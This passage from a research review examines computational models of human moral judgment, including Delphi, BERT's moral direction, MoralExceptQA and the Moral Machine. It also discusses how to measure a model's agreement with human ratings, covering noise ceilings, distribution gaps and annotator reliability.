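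They also measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the models trained with inferences had much lower perplexity than the baselines. This fits the earlier diagnosis that training directly on moral answers damages a model's general language ability. But practice at writing prose may be enough to explain the difference, since DeepSeek's explanations are ordinary prose and the baselines practised completing a fixed sentence with a label.

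Finally, the experiments leave out the 74% of the corpus on which annotators did not fully agree. This makes the training labels more reliable, but a model of moral judgment also has to cover cases that divide people. For those cases, the right output may be a prediction of how opinion will split, which three fixed answers cannot express.

### Correcting biased and toxic replies

Chen and colleagues then taught models to correct bad replies as well as judge them, using two kinds of inference. In "light-load" inference, the model looks for offensive words and removes them. In "heavy-load" inference, which is for harm that a reply only implies, the model works through the action, the consequence, the foundations and the judgment before revising the reply. They trained the heavy-load models on the Moral Integrity Corpus and tested them on other collections, which is a harder test of generalisation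 than new items from the same corpus. They also added a third small model, Qwen3-4B, to the two Llama models.

In the bias test, a model might be asked who is good at maths and give the biased reply "Thomas", although nothing in the passage answers the question. The correct revision is that there is not enough information. Chen and colleagues write that the heavy-load method worked best, but their results table lists 90% to 99% accuracy for the light-load method and 79% to 91% for the heavy-load one, so the paper's text and the column headings do not match. A second test supports the text. When they gave the diagnoses to other models without this training, heavy-load diagnoses led to correct revisions 89% to 94% of the time and light-load ones 59% to 76%. Qwen3-4B already got 88% to 94% when simply asked to make the reply less biased. A model could also do well on this test by always replying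 that there is not enough information, without diagnosing any bias.

In the toxicity test, an automatic scorer gave lower scores to less toxic revisions. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to make a reply less toxic, the average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.32. Models trained to revise replies without any reasoning did worse, scoring between 0.42 and 0.49. Scores were between 0.03 and 0.04 with the light-load method and between 0.04 and 0.06 with the heavy-load method, although the heavy-load models had not trained on toxic text of this kind. That is fairly good evidence that the training transfers to new material. But models trained on ordinary step-by-step explanations, with no prescribed questions about actions or foundations, scored 0.056 and 0.039 in two cases. Three human annotators compared 300 pairs of revisions and preferred those from the light-load method to those from ordinary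 explanations 64% of the time. This preference is not evidence for the four steps, because the light-load method asks only about offensive wording.

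## Is a language model trained on moral judgments itself a model of morality?

Liu and colleagues taught small models to write out the steps between a text and a verdict. Other researchers omit these steps and either train a language model on many human verdicts or look for verdicts in a model that has had no moral training. They then measure how often the model's verdicts match people's. These systems accept almost any sentence as input, which none of the hand-built models can do, but a system that predicts moral judgments may not explain them.

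### A moral direction in BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a direction in its representations of sentences that separates acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. They chose verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", put each into questions such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the representations of the questions for each verb. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If **m** is that direction and **u** is the representation of a new phrase, the phrase's moral score is

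score = **u** · **m**.

Dividing by the largest score, which belonged to "killing people", puts the results between −1 and 1.

29 students and 234 people recruited online answered yes or no to the same moral questions. BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and at 0.79 with the online group's. The table shows some of the scores, where 1 means everyone said yes and −1 means everyone said no.

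| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

BERT scores killing people differently from killing time, so the score does not depend on the verb alone. But it gives eating meat almost the same score as eating humans.

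Finding the direction also depended on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues picked them from a list that earlier work had already scored as positive, neutral or negative. When they used random verbs instead, the main direction correlated only moderately, at best, with human answers. BERT evidently contains information about which acts people approve of, but the researchers had to know roughly what they were looking for to find it.

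They also tested the direction on ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. ETHICS covers justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The commonsense section includes pairs of sentences that differ by a few words, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. Using the direction, they identified the better act in 84% of 966 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, although BERT had not been trained on the dataset.

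### Delphi

The best-known system trained directly on moral judgments is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how it responds to small changes in a situation. Delphi calls "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. It calls throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude.

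Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. About 1.5 million come from a corpus of rules of thumb called Social Chemistry. The rest come from ETHICS, which is a set of short moral stories, and from a set of social media posts labelled for offensiveness. The collection contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments, because the researchers generated many items from others. For example, they generated "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the label "disagree", from "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". They also turned statements into questions and added versions with different punctuation and word forms.

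Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Researchers had first trained that model on common-sense questions, because many moral judgments depend on facts such as what happens when a child touches a live socket with a coin. In about 72 hours of training on the Norm Bank, Delphi learned to give each situation a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

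Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on new items from the Norm Bank. This figure seems to come from crowdworkers who checked whether 1,000 of Delphi's answers were plausible, which is an easier standard than matching the original annotators' answers. An automatic comparison with the labels gave a similar 93.2%, but it counted "good" and "discretionary" as one class.

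OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% on the same test, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that general training does not fully enable a language model to predict moral judgments. But GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some worked examples, which put it ahead of GPT-4 without any. This suggests a different explanation for the gap, because a few examples can hardly teach a model much about morality but can show it how this dataset uses its labels. Delphi itself reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data, fewer than 2,000 items, so the model it was built on apparently already had most of what it needed. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would compare.

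### Where Delphi goes wrong

The public demonstration received more than four million questions, and users soon found bad answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that when someone asked about spending money on Christmas presents for one's children, Delphi approved of $15,000 and $15 million but called $15 billion wasteful. Other users got racist and sexist answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' admission that Delphi struggled with acts that might be illegal, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

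To measure bias in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of about 8,000 statements, most often those about poor and homeless people. When they changed the wording to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2%. So some of the apparent bias may have arisen because Delphi interpreted the first wording as a factual claim about how the world treats these groups. Delphi also labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

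Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, examined whether Delphi's answers follow any general principles. They adapted three questionnaires designed for people, asking each question in several wordings because Delphi was sensitive to phrasing. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Delphi scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. On a scale of utilitarian attitudes, it agreed with every item that supported valuing everyone's welfare equally and with none that supported harming someone for the greater good.

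This profile resembles that of young, educated, liberal Americans, and the limited information about the Norm Bank's annotators suggests that many of them fit this description. But the profile did not predict Delphi's verdicts on particular cases very well. People with such values tend to accept disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. Delphi called all five acts of this kind wrong. It also called 11 of 16 merely odd acts wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. The training data may explain this, since Jiang and colleagues deliberately mixed moral norms with social ones.

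Fraser and colleagues treat Delphi's answers to the trolley problems as another inconsistency. Delphi accepted pulling the switch, even though it rejected every questionnaire item in favour of harming some people to help others, and it rejected pushing the man off the footbridge. But these answers correctly predict human judgment, because most people give the same answers as Delphi in both cases, and a descriptive model should reproduce people's inconsistencies. Delphi also has inconsistencies that people are unlikely to share. It disagreed both with the claim that an act can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and with the claim that such an act may be wrong.

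### Whose judgments does it predict?

Some inconsistency may come from combining different people's answers. Suppose three annotators consider whether all lying is wrong, whether hiding the truth is lying, and whether hiding the truth is wrong. The first says yes to all three. The second agrees that all lying is wrong but doesn't count hiding the truth as lying, and sees nothing wrong with it. The third counts it as lying but thinks some lies are fine, including this one. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority answers are that all lying is wrong, that hiding the truth is lying, and that hiding the truth is not wrong. A model trained on majority labels would learn a set of answers that none of the annotators gave and that cannot all be true.

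Majority labels also hide disagreement. An early version of Delphi answered "aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later one answered "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most, a split that neither answer conveys. They also quote Talat and colleagues' objection that the average of moral judgments often reflects the majority or the status quo and "is not inherently correct".

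The objection is correct, but it applies only if someone uses the average to decide what is right. A descriptive model only has to predict the annotators' judgments, and it could do that by giving the proportion of people who would call an act wrong, as some researchers have proposed. Fraser and colleagues reply that 70% of people approving of an act does not settle whether a machine should do it. In one large survey, most people preferred that a self-driving car hit an overweight person rather than an athlete, but hardly anyone would want engineers to program that preference into cars.

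Delphi made the two uses easy to confuse because it answered "It's wrong" rather than "most of our annotators would call this wrong". Jiang and colleagues have since become more careful. In the 2021 paper, they wrote that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. In the 2025 version, they present the same figure as the rate of agreement with crowdworkers, whom they describe as mostly educated, white and American. They also say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions.

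### Turning a theory into questions

The Norm Bank covers a wide range of situations but rarely varies one systematically. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, took the opposite approach with MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 short cases about when it is acceptable to break a rule. Levine also helped develop the theory of resource-rational contractualism, and the cases come from that line of research. They involve three rules:

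- **No cutting in line (66 cases).** This rule is a social convention. In the study of human judgments about waiting in line, 88% of participants would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first, and 5% would let someone skip ahead whose flight leaves in three hours.
- **No interfering with someone else's property (54 cases).** Many cultures share this rule. The cases are those of Hank and his neighbour. Only 3% would let Hank break all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% would let him paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son's life.
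- **No cannonballing into the pool (28 cases).** The researchers invented this rule for a summer camp, where the splashing ruins children's art or the noise distracts them. If a bee is attacking a child, 70% would let her jump in.

For each case, the system has to predict whether most people would allow the exception. The researchers also designed a prompting method called MoralCoT (for "moral chain of thought"), which turns the contractualist theory into a series of questions for a language model. The questions cover the purpose of the rule, whether the act would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose and by how much. Each answer becomes part of the next prompt. The last question is whether, taking all this into account, it is OK to break the rule.

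The table compares MoralCoT, used with InstructGPT, with InstructGPT alone, two versions of Delphi and a rule that always answers no. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Delphi++ had extra training on questions from Delphi's public website. All scores except accuracy are F1 scores, from 0 to 100.

| System | Accuracy | F1, all cases | F1, line | F1, property | F1, pool |
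|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 60.8% | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Delphi | 61.3% | 48.5 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 44.3 |
| Delphi++ | 62.2% | 58.3 | 36.6 | 70.6 | 40.8 |
| InstructGPT | 64.4% | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 66.1% | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

Delphi did barely better than it would have by always answering no, despite scoring 92.8% on the Norm Bank. Broad training had not taught it when these rules have exceptions.

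Jin and colleagues emphasise that MoralCoT's F1 score was 6.2 points above that of the best earlier system, but it answered only two or three more of the 148 cases correctly than InstructGPT alone. Nearly all the gain in F1 came from the cases about lines, and on the property cases MoralCoT did no better than always answering no. MoralCoT also did not help predict how divided people were. InstructGPT's probability of "yes" differed from the proportion of people who said yes by 0.38 on average, with or without MoralCoT's questions, while the older GPT-3 was off by 0.27.

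If the questions work because they lead the model through the steps that people take, the model should be able to answer them. InstructGPT did worst on the question at the centre of the theory, about the purpose of the rule. Its F1 score there was 36.6, below the 41.5 that random answers got. It scored 55.0 on how much harm the act would do and 44.2 on how much benefit. When the researchers asked it to explain its verdicts, it quoted the rule in 79% of cases without mentioning the new circumstances, and it left out more than a third of the people affected.

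A simpler explanation of the gain is that the questions made the model more willing to allow exceptions. The share of its errors that came from refusing exceptions people allowed fell from 98.5% without the questions to 67% with them. Questions based on a rival theory, or a reminder that rules have exceptions, might have had the same effect. Researchers would need to test these before treating the gain as evidence for contractualism.

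All the models in this comparison date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are not evidence of what current models can do. The cases have been public since then, so a newer model that gets them right may have seen them in training.

### Prediction and explanation

The case for counting Delphi as a model of morality is that it handles the part of the problem the theories leave out. Someone using an act tree to get from "throwing a meatball" to "rude" would first have to enter the relevant facts about food, mess and manners, whereas Delphi needs only the three words. The researchers have also published the code and data and made the trained system available, so others can run it. They avoided general principles because principles often conflict, as when a lie protects a loved one's feelings, and nobody has a conclusive way to resolve the conflicts.

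The usual reply is that Delphi's 11 billion parameters do not amount to a theory. Its answers to the two trolley problems match most people's, but the match does not show which difference between the cases matters. It could be that the man is used as a means, that the act involves physical force, or, as Fraser and colleagues suggest, that "push him" sounds more violent than "pull the switch". By contrast, if people had accepted the loop case as readily as the ordinary switch case, that would have been evidence against Mikhail's act tree. Delphi's design implies no particular answer to the loop case, so a wrong answer would count against that version of the system but not against any idea about how people judge.

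Delphi is also very flexible. With 100 further training examples for each section of ETHICS, it learned to predict judgments based on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics better than the models it was built from. This is useful in a tool, but a system that adapts so easily to each theory is not itself a claim about which one resembles human judgment.

Defenders of the learned approach can answer that an accurate predictor helps researchers find a theory even if it isn't one. If Delphi predicts 90% of judgments on some set of cases and an explicit model predicts 70% from the same texts, the explicit model must be missing something, and the cases that only Delphi predicts correctly are a good place to look for what is missing. Researchers can also test a trained system on thousands of altered cases in an afternoon, which they cannot do with people. Both arguments seem right to me if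 the system's predictions depend on considerations like those people use, or are at least accurate on cases unlike its training data. The results on MoralExceptQA give little reason to assume that either is true of Delphi.

Jiang and colleagues connect Delphi with a method the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. Rawls wanted to collect many people's judgments on many cases and analyse them for common patterns. Delphi completes the collection, but it reproduces the patterns without stating them, so most of the analysis remains to be done.

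### Language models as a front end

Rawls later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", using principles to correct judgments as well as judgments to correct principles. The first of two ways the 2025 paper tries to do this is Delphi+, which adds about 200,000 crowdworker answers to questions that users had asked on the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Delphi+ rejected 0.7% of the human rights statements, compared with Delphi's 1.3%.

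The second, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi with ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not deceiving. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system works as follows:

1. GPT-3 rephrases the sentence, and a parser splits it into "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the whole sentence, the rephrasings and the parts.
3. A separate language model, COMET, infers what the event involves, such as killing an animal or protecting someone. Rules based on Gert's principles turn these inferences into further verdicts.
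4. The system discards verdicts that conflict with too many others and takes a majority vote among the rest.

For the fourth step, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the system keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it discards it. For each pair of conflicting verdicts, let *x*ᵢⱼ be 0 if it keeps both and 1 otherwise. The system then chooses the set of verdicts that maximises

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢⱼ,

where the weight *w*ᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the sentence and its rephrasings and 1 for all others. Suppose Delphi's verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" is neutral, and that this conflicts with five other verdicts that the system keeps. Keeping the neutral verdict would add 3 points and lose 5, so the system drops it.

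Delphi-Hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on difficult questions from the website and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. The principles therefore made the system safer in extreme cases but no better at predicting ordinary judgments. Jiang and colleagues do not present Gert's list as the rules people use. They write that those rules "are still largely mysterious", even though the group includes several researchers who study them.

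Delphi still supplies many of the verdicts in this design. In a stricter division of labour, the language model would extract facts from the text and an explicit formula would calculate the verdict. For Hank's offer, the model would estimate how much the neighbour would want for the damage, and a formula based on the theory of virtual bargaining would use that estimate to calculate the verdict. People could then check the estimate separately and trace a wrong verdict to either the estimate or the formula.

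Jin and colleagues tested InstructGPT on this estimate. Its answers differed from people's by 1.77 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.71 for the costs of more general actions. If the logarithms are to base 10, its answers were typically off by a factor of about 60, enough to reverse the verdict on many of the offers. If they are natural logarithms, the factor was about 6. Newer models may well estimate prices better.

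Accuracy alone would not make the design a fair test of the formula, though. When a language model supplies inputs such as "intended harm" or a neighbour "would be outraged", those inputs may already reflect whether people usually condemn such acts. The formula's success would then depend on a moral judgment already made by the language model. One check is to have people supply the same inputs, ideally without seeing the question about right and wrong, and test whether the formula still predicts the verdicts.

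## How is agreement with human moral judgments measured?

Delphi's 92.8% accuracy, MoralCoT's F1 score of 64.5 and BERT's correlation of 0.78 all measure agreement with people, but the numbers are not comparable. Each measure uses only one feature of the human answers, so the same model can score well on one and poorly on another.

### Majority labels and average ratings

To measure accuracy, researchers usually ask several people whether an act is acceptable, treat the most common answer as correct and count how often the model gives it. This treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous verdict. It also doesn't measure how wrong an act is, so murder and a white lie may both get the label "wrong". And a model can raise its score by favoring whichever label is more common. A rule that always answers "no" got 60.8% on MoralExceptQA.

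Ratings on a scale show how wrong people think an act is. Researchers usually calculate the correlation between the model's ratings and the average human rating of each case. The correlation is 1 whenever plotting one set of ratings against the other gives a rising straight line, so a model that rates every act two points more harshly than people do still gets a perfect score. Correlations also need many cases to be precise. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) calculates some correlations from only four averages, and the plausible values for one of these correlations span most of the possible range.

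The best-known result of this kind comes from Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They showed 16 short scenarios to GPT-3.5 as examples, then asked it to rate 464 others from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95, and at more than 0.93 within every gender and age group they checked. GPT-3.5 differed from people on a few cases with competing considerations, such as coaches who rooted for the opposing team, whom people condemned but the model did not.

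Dillion and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the scenarios. They called the result "just one anecdote" and made no strong claim about how closely language models' judgments match people's.

### Changing a few words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the high correlation depended on familiar wording. They changed a few words, sometimes only a single letter, in each of 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 374 passed an attention check, and randomly assigned them to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions. The table gives average ratings for four scenarios.

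| Change of wording | People: original | People: reworded | GPT-4o-mini: original | GPT-4o-mini: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 | +0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 | −1.35 | +3.86 | +3.81 |
| setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 | +1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
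| driving an hour → a second out of one's way to pick up a friend | +3.14 | +3.01 | +3.78 | +3.76 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 70B. (Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.) Rewording changed people's mean ratings by an average of 2.20 points, but the models' by only 0.42 to 1.25.

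People's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the originals. A system that gave each reworded scenario the average human rating of its original would therefore have scored 0.54, about as well as the models did.

The original scenarios were also an easy test. All 30 had a human average either below −1.9 or above +2.3. A rule that gave −1 to every bad act and +1 to every good one would correlate with the published averages at 0.99. A correlation of 0.99 on these scenarios therefore shows that a model can distinguish good acts from bad ones, but not that it can rate how good or bad they are. The full set of 464 may contain more intermediate cases.

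Some of the reworded scenarios are strange, such as helping an elderly neighbour paint his dog. A model might treat an odd word as a misprint, although Schröder and colleagues told both people and models that such words were not errors. They conclude that language models in general do not simulate human psychology, but they tested only four models, which is too few to establish that. Newer models have since replaced all four, as well as the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues used, and a current model may well distinguish "shame" from "shave". The experiment still shows that a model's ratings can correlate almost perfectly with people's on published scenarios and have large errors on slightly different ones.

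### The noise ceiling

A low correlation can also result from unreliable human ratings. If Schröder and colleagues had recruited a different group of people, the average ratings would have differed slightly, and no model can predict this random variation. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any model could reach with a particular set of ratings.

To calculate it, researchers first estimate reliability, the share of the variation between cases that is not due to chance. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of emotional reactions to pictures, gives a formula that needs only the average rating, the standard deviation and the number of raters for each case:

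*R* = (*V* − *E*) / *V*,

where *V* is the variance of the average ratings across cases and *E* is the part of it expected from chance. For each case, the chance part is the variance of the individual ratings divided by the number of raters, and *E* is the average over all cases. The ceiling is the square root of *R*, because in classical test theory that is the correlation between a measured score and the true one, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains.

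For the reworded scenarios, *V* is 1.67 and the variance of individual ratings averages 5.07. If the 374 participants were divided equally, 187 people rated each scenario, so *E* is 5.07/187 = 0.027. Reliability is then (1.67 − 0.027)/1.67 = 0.98, and the ceiling is 0.99. Noise in the human ratings therefore explains almost none of the models' shortfall.

The same scenarios would have had a much lower ceiling with fewer raters. The table gives estimates from the same data.

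| Raters per scenario | Ceiling, original scenarios | Ceiling, reworded scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 187 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With three raters per scenario, a correlation of 0.64 would have been close to the best possible. The originals allow higher correlations because their average ratings are further apart and people disagreed less about them. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people rated each case and how much the average ratings varied between cases.

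When individual ratings are available, researchers can instead split the raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full group's averages is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). For example, an *r* of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.87. Some papers, including *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), use the reliability itself as the ceiling, which would be 0.75 here. A good enough model could exceed that.

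The same paper distinguishes an ideal model from one that only matches a typical person. To find the typical person's score, researchers correlate each rater's answers with the average of everyone else's. Matching a typical person is easier, because one person's ratings are much noisier than an average. On the reworded scenarios, a typical participant's ratings would correlate with the group average at roughly 0.5, or somewhat more if some people are consistently harsher than others. The four models did about as well as a single participant. But the models' ratings stayed too close to those for the original wording, whereas individuals depart from the average in different directions.

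### When people are split

An average can also hide disagreement among people. Suppose 100 people each rate three acts from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely acceptable), and two models each rate every act 100 times.

| Act | People | Average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torturing a cat for fun | all say 1 | 1 | always 1 | always 1 |
| helping a dying patient to end her life | 50 say 1, 50 say 7 | 4 | always 4 | 1 half the time, 7 half the time |
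| returning a lost wallet | all say 7 | 7 | always 7 | always 7 |

Both models have averages of 1, 4 and 7, so both correlate perfectly with the human averages. But on the second act, Model A always answers 4, which nobody did, while Model B reproduces the split in people's answers. Model A would also answer 4 about an act that everyone rates 4, such as wearing a green hat. A measure of distance between distributions separates the two models, because all of Model A's answers on the second act would have to change to match people's, and none of Model B's would.

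GPT-3.5 behaved more like Model A in at least one respect. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) describes repeating 14 social science studies with the version that Dillion and colleagues had tested. The researchers could not analyse six of the studies because separate runs gave almost the same answer to questions on which people differ, including questions about moral philosophy. The model reproduced the original results in three of the other eight. Dillion and colleagues had warned that a language model can act as only a single participant.

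Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured distributions directly. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with 51,776 judgments by other users. For each dilemma, they asked a language model for as many answers as there were human judgments and calculated

Δ = |*P*(human) − *P*(model)|,

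where each *P* is the proportion of answers that find the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of people and 90% of the model's answers accept it, Δ is 0.3.

The average Δ was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Drawing answers from a mixture of models reduced Δ to 0.22. The models' judgments were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most divisive dilemmas Δ rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the mixture.

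A system that always gave the majority answer would show the same trend. Its Δ would be at most 0.1 when at least 90% of people agree, and 0.45 when they split 55 to 45. So the GPT models did only somewhat better on divisive dilemmas than such a system would. Chance also sets a lower limit on Δ, just as it sets an upper limit on correlation. With about 32 judgments per dilemma, even a perfect model would differ from people by about 0.10 on average when opinion is evenly divided.

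The forum's users also judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten versions. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts to prevent the models from recognising them, and kept only the 7.2% that no longer resembled posts from the forum. Human readers of the two versions gave similar answers to questions about the main facts, but a change of tone could still affect a moral judgment. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o-mini and o1, which were among those tested.

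Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They sorted the values mentioned into 60 types, such as autonomy and honesty. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of the values mentioned by models but only 35.2% of those mentioned by people. Prompting the models with values sampled from those that people typically mention on each topic improved alignment by 64.3%. This method is useful for producing more varied advice, but the variety comes from the human data, not the model.

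### Average preferences in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when an accident is unavoidable. It has collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared these decisions with those of 75 language model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters.

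He measured how much each of nine factors affected the choice, including the characters' age, sex and social status, how many there were, and whether they were crossing legally. For example, if a model spares a group 75% of the time when its members are young and 25% when they are old, the effect of age is 0.5. The distance *D* between a model and people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their nine effects. If their effects differ by 0.3 for age, 0.4 for species and 0 for the rest, *D* is 0.5. Differences on other factors could produce the same distance, so *D* does not show which factors the model and people disagree on.

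Larger models were closer to people. The relationship fitted a power law,

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10),

where *S* is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explained half of the variation in distance (an *R*² of 0.50). A logarithmic curve fitted almost as well (0.47), so the evidence for slow improvement is better than the evidence for this particular law. Takemoto also had to rely on published estimates of the size of proprietary models.

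Models that reason at length before answering made judgments closer to people's than other models of the same size did, especially among small models. Release date made no difference after accounting for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study could hardly have detected a long-term trend. Newer models have since replaced many of the models tested.

Takemoto suggests that the slow improvement reflects fundamental computational limits on acquiring human-like moral intuitions. Another possibility is that companies train their models not to discriminate by sex or status. That would keep even a very capable model's judgments some distance from those of the website's visitors, who did discriminate. The target is also a worldwide average, which may not match the preferences of any one country or person.

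### Fitting individual people

A model that reproduces the distribution of judgments on every question may still fail to predict individuals. Suppose half of a group accepts euthanasia and half accepts eating meat. The two halves could be the same people or entirely different ones, and a model could match both percentages without representing how the halves overlap.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine to estimate how much weight each visitor gave to features such as youth or being a doctor. In their model, the probability that a person makes the car swerve is

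*P*(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*)),

where *U* is the weighted total of features among those saved by swerving minus the total among those saved by staying. Each person's weights come from a bell curve centred on the group's average weights. With only a few decisions from someone, the model assumes that this person resembles the group, and it relies more on the person's own choices as they accumulate.

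A typical visitor judges 13 scenarios, so Kim and colleagues fitted the model to the first eight and predicted the other five. As they added more people to the data, up to 128, the model's predictions improved and became more accurate than those of models that used only group weights or treated each person in isolation. The improvement is evidence that people have stable differences in their moral weights and that knowing the group's weights helps to estimate each person's.

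Models fitted to individuals can have thousands of weights, and a model with enough weights can fit noise. One safeguard is to penalise complexity. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. Lower values are better, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit by a minimum amount.

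AIC's penalty for extra parameters has little effect in very large datasets. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed about 15 million Moral Machine decisions. Their psychological model had 22 parameters and their neural network more than 3,000, but the network had the better AIC. With that much data, 3,000 extra parameters improve the AIC if they raise ln *L* by more than about 0.0002 per decision. Agrawal and colleagues therefore also fitted the models to 80% of the decisions and tested them on the other 20%.

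The network did better on the held-out decisions too, so the psychological model was missing something predictable. Agrawal and colleagues used the network's predictions to look for it, because some of the data were misleading. In one dilemma, a car was heading towards four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, more than 99% of 649 participants let it kill the people. Both models predicted the opposite. Random variation is very unlikely to produce such a result with 649 participants, so the decisions may have been recorded incorrectly.

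They then added principles to the psychological model, such as what to do when the two groups differ in age or sex. This closed much of the gap and kept the model easy to interpret. The approach applies the argument that an accurate predictor can help researchers find a theory.

The difficulty of a held-out test depends on which cases are held out. A random fifth of the Moral Machine data contains the same characters and the same kind of choice as the rest. Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios were a harder test because they changed what the models had to detect.

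### Treating disagreement as error

Another way to deal with disagreement is to estimate how reliable each person is. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, did this for the task of detecting moral foundations in tweets, news and Reddit comments. They used more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. Their Bayesian model estimates how often each annotator misses a foundation that is present and how often the annotator reports one that isn't. It then calculates the probability of each possible label *k* for a text:

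*P*(*k*) ∝ *π*(*k*) × *θ*₁ × *θ*₂ × …,

where *π*(*k*) is how common the label is and each *θ* is the probability that an annotator would give the observed answer if *k* were correct.

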